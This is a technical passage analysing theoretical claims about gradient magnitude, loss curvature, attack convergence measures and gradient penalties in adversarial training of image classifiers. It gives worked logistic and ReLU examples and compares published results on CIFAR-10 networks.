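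H(x) = s(1 − s) w wᵀ.

A small step v changes the gradient by approximately Hv = s(1 − s)(w·v) w. For steps with ‖v‖∞ ≤ 1, the largest value of |w·v| is ‖w‖₁, so the largest ℓ1 norm of Hv is s(1 − s)‖w‖₁². The product s(1 − s) is largest at s = ½, where it equals ¼, so

l_xx = ‖w‖₁² / 4.

The gradient norm is s‖w‖₁, and s is positive at every input, so the loss has no stationary point unless the weights are all zero. Its curvature constant is still finite.

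In one dimension with w = 1, the curvature constant is 0.25. With y = +1, ε = 0.03 and a clean input of 0.03, the attack moves the input to x' = 0, where s = 0.5 and the gradient norm is 0.5. The left side of the theorem is then 0.5/0.06, or about 8.3, which is about 33 times the true constant. The factor |x| is 1 here, so it does not reduce this gap.

The same thing happens in the image-sized example from the first section, with ‖w‖₁ = 30.72, a margin of 0.9 and ε = 8/255. The gradient norm at the adversarial example is 15.8. Dividing it by 2ε gives 252.6, which exceeds the curvature constant of 235.9, so the inequality without |x| is false. Dividing also by |x| = 3,072 reduces the left side to 0.08, so the printed inequality is true, although its proof does not apply. In this model, at this ε and s = 0.5, the printed inequality fails only if ‖w‖₁ is below about 0.01, which would make the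 classifier's output almost constant over all images. Testing the printed inequality on images would therefore almost never reveal the missing stationary point.

For networks with several classes, the proofs in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) give the input gradient of cross-entropy as −Jᵀ(y − p), where J is the Jacobian of the logits, p is the vector of class probabilities, and y is a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Softmax never gives any class a probability of exactly 1, so y − p is never zero. The gradient can therefore vanish only where Jᵀ maps this vector to zero, for example where every logit is locally constant. A deep network may have such inputs, but the form of the loss does not ensure that one lies within 8/255 of a given training image.

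### The sources of the assumption

Wang and colleagues attribute the Lipschitz condition on the gradient to a 2018 paper by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, but whether a particular network satisfies the condition depends on its activation functions. ReLU activations can cause it to fail.

For the stationary point x*, Wang and colleagues cite *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (2020), in which Deng, He, Huang and Su prove that projected gradient ascent, a gradient-based attack, rapidly finds a local maximum of the loss. The proof covers what that paper calls the initial phase of adversarial training, when the weights come from Xavier initialisation, a random draw whose spread depends on the layer sizes. Wang and colleagues train on clean images for the first epoch and make their first adversarial examples in the second, so training has already moved the weights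 away from that distribution by the time they need x*.

A local maximum is also not necessarily a stationary point. A continuous loss always has a maximum over the ε-ball, but if the maximum is on the edge, the gradient there can be non-zero and point outwards. If the loss is smooth and the maximum is inside the ball, the gradient there is zero. One proof in *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2021) explicitly assumes that the local maximum lies inside the feasible region, where the constraint has no effect on it, and that every eigenvalue of the Hessian there is at most −c for some positive c.

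A ReLU network trained with cross-entropy almost never has a maximum of that kind. Between its kinks the logits are linear functions of the input, so the Hessian of the loss is

Jᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) J,

where diag(p) is the matrix with the class probabilities on its diagonal. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* factors the middle matrix into a matrix times its own transpose. The Hessian therefore has no negative eigenvalues, and the loss is convex on each linear piece of the network. A stationary point in the interior of a piece is a minimum over that piece. It can be a local maximum as well only if all the differences between logits are constant nearby.

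Any other local maximum inside the ε-ball must lie on a kink, where the slope can jump from positive to negative without passing through zero, as it does at the top of −|x|. The proof of Theorem 1 would still work if x* were a minimum or a saddle point, and x* was a minimum in the squared-error example. But Wang and colleagues argue from the existence of a local maximum, which does not guarantee a stationary point for these networks.

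### Infinite curvature in ReLU networks

Kinks are a problem for the Lipschitz condition as well. For 100 · max(0, x − a), whose slope jumps from 0 to 100 at a, two inputs on either side of a at distance h from each other give the ratio

(change in gradient) / (change in input) = 100/h,

which grows without limit as h shrinks. No finite l_xx satisfies the condition. The same happens in a deep ReLU network if its loss gradient jumps anywhere in the ε-ball, because inputs just on either side of the jump give arbitrarily large ratios. The theorem then states that a finite number is at most infinity, which is true and gives no information.

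A ball without such a jump has a finite constant, which comes only from the curvature of the cross-entropy. For large image networks, such balls are likely to be tiny, because thousands of ReLUs can switch on or off as the pixels vary. Wang and colleagues ran their experiments on PreAct-ResNet 18 and Wide-ResNet 34, whose standard designs use ReLUs throughout.

Computing the Hessian at individual inputs does not detect these jumps, because the logits of a ReLU network have zero second derivatives at almost every input and their gradients change only at the kinks. *Curvature in the Looking-Glass* (Duersch, Catanach and colleagues, 2024) finds a similar problem for the loss as a function of the weights. The Hessian does not always approximate the curvature of the loss well near the gradient discontinuities that ReLUs create.

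Smoothing the activation makes l_xx finite, but its value may then depend mainly on the smoothing. For example, log(1 + exp(βt))/β is a smooth version of ReLU that never differs from it by more than 0.7/β, and its largest second derivative is β/4. With β = 1,000, it differs from ReLU by less than 0.001 and its largest second derivative is 250. Multiplying β by ten brings the function closer to ReLU but also multiplies its largest second derivative by ten. Two networks can therefore make nearly identical predictions on every image and have very different values of l_xx. Entesari and colleagues avoid this problem by restricting their theory to continuously differentiable networks.

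### A bound that needs no stationary point

Comparing the adversarial example with the clean image instead of with x* removes the need for a stationary point. The resulting bound is

(‖∇f(x')‖₁ − ‖∇f(x)‖₁) / ε ≤ l_xx.

This report derives the bound from Wang and colleagues' Lipschitz condition; they do not state it themselves. By the triangle inequality, the difference between the two norms is at most ‖∇f(x') − ∇f(x)‖₁. The Lipschitz condition bounds this quantity by l_xx ‖x' − x‖∞, which is at most l_xx ε because the attacker's budget is ε. The argument uses only x and x', which every attack already has. An FGSM attack from x has already computed the gradient at x, so computing the bound takes one more backward pass, at x'.

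In the linear case the two norms are equal and the bound is 0, which is correct. In the one-dimensional logistic example the gradient norm rises from 0.4925 to 0.5, and the bound matches the true constant of 0.25 to three decimal places. For the image-sized classifier the norm rises from 8.9 to 15.8, and the bound is 222, about 6% below the true constant of 235.9.

The bound is informative when the gradient norm differs considerably between x and x'. If the ε-ball contains a stationary point, ‖∇f(x')‖₁/(2ε) is also a valid bound, and the new bound is larger than it exactly when the gradient norm more than doubles from x to x'.

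The roles of x and x' can also be exchanged, so a fall in the gradient norm also implies that the loss curves between them. Suppose the gradient norm is 1 at the clean image and 0 at the adversarial example, with ε = 8/255. The exchanged bound gives l_xx ≥ 31.9, whereas Theorem 1 gives only l_xx ≥ 0.

Whether the norm rises or falls depends on the curvature along the attack. If g and H are the gradient and Hessian at x, then a small step δ changes the gradient to approximately g + Hδ. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) uses this expansion for the step −α·sign(g), which lowers the loss. The squared Euclidean norm of the gradient then changes by approximately

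−2α gᵀH sign(g) + α² sign(g)ᵀH² sign(g).

For an FGSM step of size α, which raises the loss, the first term has the opposite sign. The second term is never negative. The gradient's Euclidean norm therefore rises if gᵀH sign(g) is positive. If it is negative, the norm falls for small enough steps.

The ℓ1 norm gives a simpler formula. If no entry of the gradient g changes sign, an FGSM step changes the norm by approximately ε vᵀHv, where v = sign(g). Dividing by ε gives vᵀHv, the second derivative of the loss along the attack direction. The new bound therefore measures the average curvature in that direction over the step.

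If the loss is convex between x and x', an FGSM step cannot reduce the gradient's ℓ₁ norm, and this holds without approximation. A convex function's slope never decreases along the step direction v, so ∇f(x')·v is at least ∇f(x)·v, which equals ‖∇f(x)‖₁. By the definition of the dual norm, ∇f(x')·v is also at most ‖∇f(x')‖₁. So if a ReLU network's gradient norm falls after an FGSM step under cross-entropy, the step has crossed at least one kink.

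Comparing norms misses changes in direction. If the gradient is (1, 0) at x and (0, 1) at x', both norms are 1, yet the gradient has changed completely. Keeping the vectors gives a bound that is never weaker:

‖∇f(x') − ∇f(x)‖₁ / ‖x' − x‖∞ ≤ l_xx.

In this example its numerator is 2. Both versions also apply to the curvature constant anchored at x, because one of the two inputs is always x. Entesari and colleagues use upper bounds on that constant in their certificates. With the gradient of the margin in place of the gradient of the loss, both versions can show that a claimed upper bound is too small.

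Both versions miss curvature that cancels out between the two inputs. In the earlier example f(x) = σ(100(x − a)), the slope is 0.0045 at both the clean input and the adversarial example, so both versions give 0, although l_xx is 962. For a ReLU network with an infinite l_xx, the inequality again holds trivially, but the ratio on its left side is still finite and measures how much the gradient changes between the clean image and the attacked one, per unit of perturbation.

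### From the Lipschitz constant to curvature

Wang and colleagues posted their paper in March 2021 and revised it in March 2023 under a new title, *Dynamic Efficient Adversarial Training Guided by Gradient Magnitude*. The revised abstract states that the gradient's magnitude "correlates with the curvature of the trained model's loss landscape", as does the abstract of a 2022 workshop version. The revised abstract does not mention a Lipschitz constant, but the project's code page, which uses the new title, still describes a connection with the network's "local Lipschitz constant".

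The revised abstract corrects the first by calling l_xx curvature. It also changes the kind of claim, since a lower bound holds for every loss that meets its assumptions, whereas a correlation describes how two quantities vary together across a set of networks. The theorem does not establish a correlation, because the gradient at x' can be small whatever the curvature, and it can be large with no curvature if there is no stationary point nearby.

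There are reasons to expect some correlation. In the logistic model, shrinking the weights lowers both the largest possible slope, ‖w‖₁, and the curvature constant, ‖w‖₁²/4. Entesari and colleagues prove a rule for deeper networks that points the same way. In the Euclidean norm, if an inner function feeds an outer one, the curvature constant of the combination is at most

(curvature of inner) × (slope of outer) + (curvature of outer) × (slope of inner)²,

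where each slope and curvature is the corresponding Lipschitz constant. Training that makes the layers less steep therefore lowers this upper limit on the curvature as well.

A change in the network's confidence can move gradient size and curvature in opposite directions. At an input where the logistic model assigns probability s to the wrong class, the gradient norm is s‖w‖₁ and the local curvature is s(1 − s)‖w‖₁². If a stronger attack raises s from 0.5 to 0.9 with the weights unchanged, the gradient norm at the adversarial example rises by 80% and the curvature there falls by 64%. Whether gradient size follows curvature in a trained network therefore depends on how much training changes the weights and how much it changes the confidence, and only measurements on trained networks can show how large each change is.

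## Whether a small gradient marks a strong attack

Wang and colleagues also use gradient size to judge the attack. They argue that a small ‖∇f(x')‖₁ means x' is close to a local maximum of the loss, and they later treat the gradient sum l_X as a measure of the quality of the training examples. This argument, which is separate from their theorem, holds for an attack that ends at a smooth maximum inside the ε-ball. But attacks usually end on the edge of the ball, where the loss can be at its maximum and still have a large gradient.

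### Maxima inside the ball and on its edge

Inside the ball, the attacker can move every pixel in either direction, so the gradient is zero at a smooth local maximum there. At ℓ∞ distance r from such a maximum, the gradient's ℓ1 norm is at most l_xx r.

On the edge of the ball, at least one pixel has changed by the full ε and can only move back. At a maximum, a pixel at +ε can have any positive partial derivative, because the attacker cannot raise the pixel further, and a pixel at −ε can have any negative one. At a corner, every pixel is at its limit, so a maximum there can have a gradient of any size, as long as it points outwards. If the loss is differentiable at a corner and every partial derivative is non-zero and points outwards, the corner is a local maximum, because every small step back into the ball lowers the loss.

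Attacks on image networks often end at or near corners. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) reports that PGD run to convergence on CIFAR-10 mostly ends at corners, with similar results on ImageNet. In *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020) measured the ratio ‖δ‖₂/(ε√d) for perturbations δ of CIFAR-10 images with d entries. The ratio is 1 at a corner and smaller elsewhere. For 20-step Frank–Wolfe attacks, it was close to 1 on adversarially trained networks of three architectures and lower on ordinary ones. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts also prove that a high ratio means the signs of the gradient changed little along the attack's path.

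They also warn that PGD can reach a high ratio just by taking large steps. Wang and colleagues train with steps of 10/255 and ε = 8/255, so two steps in the same direction move a pixel from any starting value in the ball to its limit.

*Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, which Wang and colleagues cite for their stationary point, also locates the maximum on the edge of the perturbation ball. It analyses a wide two-layer network with random weights, a smooth activation and squared-error loss, for small Euclidean perturbations. With high probability, the gradient does not vanish anywhere in the ball, and projected gradient ascent approaches such a maximum.

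Even inside the ball, a small gradient need not indicate a maximum. The cross-entropy loss of a ReLU network is convex within each region where the network is linear, so a stationary point inside such a region is a local minimum rather than the maximum the attacker wants, unless the loss is flat nearby.

### The gain that an attack has missed

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, had already rejected the gradient norm as a test of whether an attack had converged. (Their first author is Yisen Wang, and the 2021 paper's is Fu Wang.) They replaced it with the first-order stationary condition,

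c(x') = max ⟨u − x', ∇f(x')⟩, over all u with ‖u − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

The inner product is the linear approximation at x' of the change in loss from x' to u. So c(x') is the most the linearised loss can increase from its value at x' within the ball. It is never negative, because the attacker can stay at x'. The idea comes from the Frank–Wolfe gap, a standard convergence test in constrained optimisation.

To find a closed form, write u − x' as (u − x) − (x' − x). Only the first part depends on u, so

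c(x') = max ⟨u − x, ∇f(x')⟩ − ⟨x' − x, ∇f(x')⟩.

By the definition of the dual norm, the remaining maximum is ε‖∇f(x')‖₁, and hence

c(x') = ε‖∇f(x')‖₁ − ⟨x' − x, ∇f(x')⟩.

Each pixel makes its own contribution to this total. If a pixel has partial derivative gᵢ, it contributes nothing when it is already at the limit that gᵢ favours, ε|gᵢ| when the attack has not moved it, and 2ε|gᵢ| when it is at the wrong limit. The condition is zero exactly when every pixel is at the favoured limit or has a zero partial derivative. That covers stationary points inside the ball as well as corners where the gradient points outwards. (The formula ignores the valid range of pixel values. A black pixel that the gradient favours darkening still adds to c(x'), though no valid image could realise that gain.)

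Rearranging the closed form splits the gradient norm into two parts:

‖∇f(x')‖₁ = c(x')/ε + ⟨x' − x, ∇f(x')⟩/ε.

The term c(x')/ε is the gain the attack missed per unit of budget. The other term is the slope of the loss along the attack's perturbation, on the same scale. A large gradient can mean that the attack stopped too early, or that it moved in the right direction and the loss was still rising at the limit of its budget.

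Let the loss be the linear function f(x) = 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 5, and let ε = 0.1. The gradient is (3, −4) everywhere, so its ℓ1 norm is always 7.

| Perturbation x' − x | Change in loss | Gradient norm | Missed gain c(x') | Norm as missed gain/ε + slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 7 | 0.7 | 7 + 0 |
| (0.1, 0) | +0.3 | 7 | 0.4 | 4 + 3 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | −0.1 | 7 | 0.8 | 8 − 1 |
| (0.1, −0.1) | +0.7 | 7 | 0 | 0 + 7 |

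The last perturbation is the best possible attack, and its gradient is exactly as large as with no attack at all.

The two measures can also move in opposite directions. For the image-sized logistic classifier, the gradient norm rises from the clean image to the optimal adversarial example, while c falls from 0.28 to 0. Treating a small gradient as a sign of a strong attack would therefore rank the clean image above the optimal adversarial example.

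One weakness of the condition is that it depends on the scale of the loss. Multiplying the loss by 0.01 multiplies c by 0.01 without changing the strength of the attack, so c means little without the size of the gradient. The ratio c(x')/(ε‖∇f(x')‖₁) removes this effect. It is 0 for an attack that the linear approximation cannot improve, 1 for no perturbation, and 2 when every pixel is at the wrong limit.

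The linear approximation may also be poor. If the gradient-Lipschitz constant is finite, the true remaining gain satisfies

max f(u) − f(x') ≤ c(x') + 2 l_xx ε²,

because any two points in the ball are at most 2ε apart. Where the loss is convex, c is a lower limit on the remaining gain. At the clean image of the logistic classifier, c is 0.28, but the best attack raises the loss by 0.38.

### How well the condition tracked attacks and robustness

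Wang, Ma and colleagues trained an eight-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 against ten-step PGD with ε = 8/255. They attacked the test images in the same way and sorted the results into 20 groups by their value of c, from 0 to 0.1. Groups with lower c had lower accuracy and higher loss, and both relationships were roughly linear. The groups contain different images, so some of the pattern may reflect how hard each image is to classify. The researchers also followed the attack step by step on 20 randomly chosen images. c fell consistently towards zero, while the loss rose and levelled off at very different values for different images. This is better evidence that c tracks an attack's progress, because it compares each image with itself.

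They then asked whether c at the end of training predicts the network's robustness. With 20 PGD steps in training, step sizes of ε/2 and ε/4 gave the most robust networks, and with those step sizes, c was also more concentrated near zero. The distribution of the loss hardly differed between settings. With the step size fixed at ε/6, increasing the number of steps from 10 to 40 had little effect on robustness or the distribution of c. Twelve steps of that size in one direction cross the whole ball, so the extra steps made little difference.

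A later experiment suggests that this may not hold for other measurements along the attack path. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded 20-step PGD attacks on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images, using 3,000 correctly classified images per network. Adversarially trained networks with substantially different robust accuracies had similar average loss curves and similar agreement between successive gradients. They differed more clearly in the number of steps before the prediction changed. Durgule did not measure c, but the result agrees with the 2019 finding that the loss reached by an attack is a poor indicator of the network's robustness.

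### A training schedule based on the condition

c was much lower at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100. Wang, Ma and colleagues concluded that strong attacks were easy to find early on and that the network was overfitting to them. Smaller gradients at epoch 10 could also explain the difference, since c cannot exceed 2ε‖∇f(x')‖₁.

To test their explanation, they replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 epochs. Robustness improved, and the share of late training examples with c below 0.1 rose from under 30% to over 35%. This supports using weaker attacks early in training, whatever the reason for the low values of c.

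Their dynamic schedule sets a target for each epoch t,

c_t = max(c_max − t·c_max/T', 0).

On CIFAR-10 they trained for 120 epochs with c_max = 0.5 and T' = 100, so the target was 0.25 at epoch 50 and zero from epoch 100. At each PGD step, up to a maximum of ten, the algorithm computes c for every image and stops perturbing those already below the target. They compared this with standard PGD training and with curriculum training, in which the number of PGD steps grows over time. The table gives accuracy in per cent. C&W is a 30-step version of the Carlini–Wagner attack.

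| Network and training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight layers, standard | 66.31 | 48.65 | 40.02 | 36.33 |
| Eight layers, curriculum | 72.40 | 50.47 | 40.12 | 35.77 |
| Eight layers, dynamic | 72.17 | 52.81 | 42.40 | 37.26 |
| WideResNet, standard | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 | 46.8 |
| WideResNet, curriculum | 77.43 | 57.17 | 46.06 | 42.28 |
| WideResNet, dynamic | 85.03 | 63.53 | 48.70 | 47.27 |

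The dynamic schedule raised accuracy over standard training by 2 to 3 points against PGD but by less than 1 point against C&W. The table gives no spread across repeated runs. On handwritten digits, the gain against 20-step PGD was 0.65 points. When the attacks came from a separate network, the eight-layer CIFAR-10 network gained about 6 points, but its accuracy on clean images had risen by nearly as much.

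Attacks this short may also overstate robustness. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) warns that PGD may need thousands of steps to estimate robustness accurately.

Wang, Ma and colleagues report that the final values of c for the three eight-layer networks were in line with the networks' robustness. The dynamic network had the most examples with low c, followed by the curriculum network and then the standard one. Robustness follows that order under PGD, but under C&W the curriculum network is the least robust. So c was a fair guide to robustness against the kind of attack used in training, but was less reliable for a different kind.

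### The convergence theorem

Wang, Ma and colleagues also prove that training converges if the attacks are good enough by this measure. Let L_S(θ) be the average worst-case loss over the training set when the network has weights θ. If every adversarial example has c ≤ δ, where δ is now a tolerance, then after T updates with a suitable learning rate

average of E‖∇L_S(θᵗ)‖₂² ≤ 4σ√(LΔ/T) + 2L_θx² δ/μ.

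Here Δ is the starting loss minus the lowest possible loss, σ² bounds the variance of the gradient estimates, and L is the gradient-Lipschitz constant of L_S. The constant L_θx limits how fast the gradient with respect to the weights changes as the input moves. The first term halves when training runs four times as long. The second term does not depend on T, so if the attacks are weak, the theorem cannot guarantee that training gets arbitrarily close to a stationary point, however long it runs.

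The constant μ comes from the assumption that the loss is strongly concave in the input throughout the ball, which means that it curves downwards in every direction at a rate of at least μ. There is then a single best adversarial example x̂, and the proof shows that

μ‖x' − x̂‖₂² ≤ c(x') ≤ δ.

This is a precise version of the claim that an attack is close to the maximum, with c instead of gradient size. But Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018) prove in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* that the loss of a ReLU network has no downward curvature at almost every input, so it is not strongly concave. The theorem therefore does not explain the gains in the table if those networks used ReLUs, and a small c does not show that an attack on a ReLU network is near the best one.

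### What gradient size still says about an attack

One part of the 2021 interpretation holds even if the loss is not concave. Since c(x') ≤ 2ε‖∇f(x')‖₁, a small gradient guarantees that the linearised loss can increase only slightly further. At ε = 8/255, a gradient norm of 1 limits that increase to 0.063. The bound applies to the predicted gain from the next step, not to the loss already reached. In the earlier example f(x) = σ(100(x − a)), both c and the gradient are tiny at the clean input, but the attack can still raise the loss from almost 0 to almost 1 because a linear approximation at that input misses the steep part of the curve.

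A large gradient gives no comparable information about the quality of the attack. If the attack has ended near a corner with the gradient pointing outwards, most of the gradient norm comes from the slope along the perturbation. A rise in l_X during training can therefore mean that the attacks have become weaker, or that they are as good as before and the loss has become steeper in their direction. The inner product ⟨x' − x, ∇f(x')⟩ distinguishes these cases and requires no further backward pass once the gradient at x' is available.

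## The argument from gradient size to the benefit of training

Wang and colleagues treat the size of the gradient as "a reflection of the training effect", so they take a smaller gradient at adversarial examples to show that training has helped. Their theorem does not support this, because it gives a lower bound on curvature. Nor does a small gradient indicate a strong attack. A better argument starts from the loss. Adversarial training penalises the gradient, and a small gradient at x' limits how far the attack has raised the loss, so if the gradient shrinks during training, attacks should be doing less damage. This shows a gain in robustness only if the scale of the logits stays fixed and the gradients accurately describe how the loss changes nearby.

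### Training against attacks penalises the gradient

Let δ be any perturbation with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. Integrating the gradient along the segment from x to x + δ gives

f(x + δ) = f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ + ∫₀¹ (∇f(x + tδ) − ∇f(x))·δ dt.

If the gradient has Lipschitz constant l_xx, the difference of gradients inside the integral has ℓ1 norm at most l_xx tε, so the integral is at most l_xx ε²/2 in absolute value. The largest possible value of ∇f(x)·δ is ε‖∇f(x)‖₁. Hence

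max f(x + δ) = f(x) + ε‖∇f(x)‖₁, with an error of at most l_xx ε²/2.

Adversarial training minimises the average of the left side over the training images. To first order in ε, it therefore minimises the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the gradient. For the image-sized logistic classifier of the earlier sections, the formula predicts a rise of 0.28. The true rise is 0.38, which is within the upper limit of 0.39 given by including the error term.

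Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, prove this equivalence for training on an equal mix of clean and attacked images. The penalty is then (ε/2)‖∇f(x)‖₁, because only half of the loss comes from attacked images. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, convolutional networks trained with an explicit gradient penalty closely matched those trained on attacks. But they tested vulnerability with perturbations of 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of the 8/255 that Wang and colleagues use. Moving to the larger budget multiplies the penalty term by about 6 and the limit on the error by about 39.

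Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, derive a penalty on the squared gradient by changing the attacker's constraint. Instead of a fixed budget, the attacker pays a cost of ‖v‖²/(2δ) for a perturbation v, where δ is now a positive number that sets the price. If C is the largest upward curvature of the loss and δ is below 1/C, the attacker's best net gain is at most

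(δ / (2(1 − δC))) ‖∇f(x)‖²,

with the gradient in the dual norm. As δC approaches 1, this limit grows without bound, so here too the gradient controls the attack only while the curvature is low.

The penalty applies to the gradient at the clean image x, whereas the gradient sum l_X uses gradients at adversarial examples x'. The earlier comparison bounds the difference between the gradient norms at x and x' only by l_xx ε, so training can shrink the gradient at x and leave a large one at x' if the loss curves sharply in between. Training also minimises the sum of f(x) and the penalty, which it can lower by reducing f(x) while the gradient grows. Helland and VanHoudnos, in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, say that the ordinary loss orients the decision boundary and the gradient penalty smooths the classifier around the data.

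They add that the penalty therefore acts on the local Lipschitz constant, which is a stronger claim than the expansion supports. The constant is the largest gradient norm in a region, while the expansion involves only one gradient per image. *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust* (Finlay, Calder and colleagues, 2018) shows that one-step adversarial training penalises the average gradient norm over the data, and proposes a separate penalty for the maximum. The average can fall while the maximum rises. For example, if four images all have gradient norms of 2 before an epoch and have norms of 1, 1, 1 and 4 after it, the average falls from 2 to 1.75 but the maximum doubles.

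Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, obtain a stronger result for an attack that maximises the ℓq distance between the logits at the clean and perturbed inputs, instead of the cross-entropy. Suppose that the whole ball lies inside one linear piece of a ReLU network. A perturbation δ then changes the logits by exactly Jδ, where J is their Jacobian at x, and the largest possible change is ε times the operator norm of J, which is the most that J can stretch a step of length 1. Roth and colleagues prove that, as the attack's step size tends to infinity, training against this attack is equivalent to penalising that operator norm. If both inputs and logits use the ℓ∞ norm, the operator norm is the largest value of ‖∇z_k‖₁ over all the logits, so the penalty depends on the slope of the logits regardless of how confident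 the network is.

A ball of radius 8/255 around an image probably crosses many linear pieces, so the theorem does not apply exactly to the networks that Wang and colleagues trained. Roth and colleagues argue that the theorem holds approximately wherever the Jacobian is nearly constant. When they adversarially trained a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the linear approximation at an image stayed accurate out to the perturbation size used in training, even in adversarial directions. It was much less accurate for an ordinarily trained network. Adversarial training also reduced the singular values of the Jacobian, which are its stretching factors in the Euclidean norm, at 200 test images and their attacked versions. It had no visible effect on the size of the linear pieces around random inputs far from the data, so any reduction in slope is local.

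Roth and colleagues also disagree that penalising the loss gradient is enough. The loss gradient combines the rows of the Jacobian J with a single set of weights, so the penalty constrains J in only one direction, and a multi-step attack can find a steeper one. They give this as the reason gradient penalties and one-step training protect too little against iterative attacks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found almost the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability for both kinds of training, but they used a small perturbation budget, for which the first-order approximation should work best.

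### How far the gradient at x' limits the damage

Suppose that the loss is convex along the segment from x to x'. A convex function lies above its tangents, so the tangent at x' gives f(x) ≥ f(x') + ∇f(x')·(x − x'). Rearranging and applying the definition of the dual norm gives

f(x') − f(x) ≤ ∇f(x')·(x' − x) ≤ ε‖∇f(x')‖₁.

The left side is the damage that the attack has done. Without convexity, the integral formula from x' back to x gives the same bound with a curvature term:

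f(x') − f(x) ≤ ε‖∇f(x')‖₁ + l_xx ε²/2.

For an FGSM attack on a convex loss, the gradients at the clean input x and the adversarial example x' bound the increase in loss. The loss rises by at least ε‖∇f(x)‖₁, because the tangent at x lies below the function, and by at most ε‖∇f(x')‖₁. In the image-sized logistic classifier, the upper bound is 0.50.

The loss of a ReLU network is convex on each linear piece, so the near-linearity that Roth and colleagues measured makes the first inequality more plausible for adversarially trained networks than for ordinary ones. The inequality can still fail where the segment crosses kinks. It also fails for the steep sigmoid from the section on lower bounds, where it would use the gradient at x' to limit the rise in loss to 0.0009, but the loss rises by almost 1. The version with l_xx still holds there, but it only limits the rise to about 19, which is useless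 for a function that never exceeds 1.

Neither inequality covers other perturbations in the ball. If the loss is convex over the whole ball, a zero gradient at x' means that the attack did no damage, as the bound implies, but the worst perturbation in the ball may still do severe damage. A small gradient at x' is therefore reassuring only when other evidence shows that the attack was strong, such as a small missed gain c(x') together with low curvature.

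Damage to the loss also differs from a wrong prediction. If ℓ₀ is a level of loss below which the network is always correct, an attack has to close the gap ℓ₀ − f(x) before it can succeed. For cross-entropy, ℓ₀ can be log 2. Finlay and Oberman derive a condition under which no perturbation of size up to ε changes the class:

f(x) + ε‖∇f(x)‖₁ + ω(ε) ≤ ℓ₀.

Here ω(ε) is the largest amount by which the loss can exceed its linear approximation, for any input and any perturbation of size ε. It is at most l_xx ε²/2. A small gradient is therefore one of three conditions that together make a network robust at x. The other two are that the loss at x is well below the threshold and that the linear approximation is good.

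Suppose a logistic model has a margin of 2 at a clean input and ‖w‖₁ = 10. The loss is then 0.127, the gradient norm is 1.19 and l_xx is 25. The condition guarantees the prediction for every ε up to 0.17, which is close to the true limit of 0.2. For deep networks, Finlay and Oberman have to estimate ω(ε) by sampling and extrapolating, as in CLEVER, so the result is not a guarantee.

### Confidence and slope in the loss gradient

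Even if the gradient does limit the damage, the loss has no fixed unit. Cross-entropy can be written as

f(x) = log(1 + Σ exp(z_k − z_y)),

where the sum runs over the wrong classes k. Differentiating the logarithm gives a fraction whose numerator is Σ exp(z_k − z_y) ∇(z_k − z_y) and whose denominator is 1 + Σ exp(z_k − z_y). Each exponential divided by that denominator is the softmax probability p_k, so

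∇f(x) = Σ p_k ∇(z_k − z_y).

Let q = 1 − p_y be the error probability, the total that the network assigns to the wrong classes. Taking q out of the sum leaves weights p_k/q that add up to 1:

‖∇f(x)‖₁ = q · ‖ Σ (p_k/q) ∇(z_k − z_y) ‖₁.

The first factor measures confidence. The second measures how steeply the wrong logits gain on the right one, averaged over the wrong classes. (Simon-Gabriel and colleagues give the same decomposition with the opposite sign, which leaves the norm unchanged.)

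The gradient can therefore shrink for three reasons. The logits may have become less steep, which improves robustness if the margin does not shrink as well. The network may have become more confident in the true class, which may or may not improve robustness. The gradients of two rival classes may point in opposite directions and cancel. For example, two rivals may have the same probability, with one gaining on the true class at rate 50 when a pixel brightens and the other gaining at rate 50 when it darkens. The loss gradient is then zero, although a change in either direction could cause a misclassification.

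Simon-Gabriel and colleagues conclude from the decomposition that reducing ordinary classification error is still a valid defense against adversarial examples, because a lower error probability means a smaller gradient. That holds if the network becomes more confident by widening the margin relative to the slope. But the network also becomes more confident when every logit grows by the same factor, for example when the last layer's weights and biases double, and this changes no prediction on any image, clean or attacked.

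### What rescaling does to the logistic model

With ε = 0.1, the best attack on the earlier logistic model, which has margin 2 and ‖w‖₁ = 10, lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁ = 1. The gradient norm at x' is 10σ(−1) = 2.69, where σ is the logistic function. The table compares this model with rescaled copies and with a second model that has the same margin but smaller weights. For these models, the safe radius is exactly the margin divided by ‖w‖₁.

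| Model | Margin at x | ‖w‖₁ | Safe radius | Gradient norm at x | Gradient norm at x' | Loss at x' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | 1.19 | 2.69 | 0.313 |
| Second model | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.184 |
| First model, weights halved | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 1.34 | 1.89 | 0.474 |
| First model, weights doubled | 4 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 2.38 | 0.127 |
| First model, weights times 4 | 8 | 40 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.018 |

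The argument works for the first two models. The gradient at x' falls from 2.69 in the first to 0.67 in the second, and the safe radius rises from 0.2 to 0.5.

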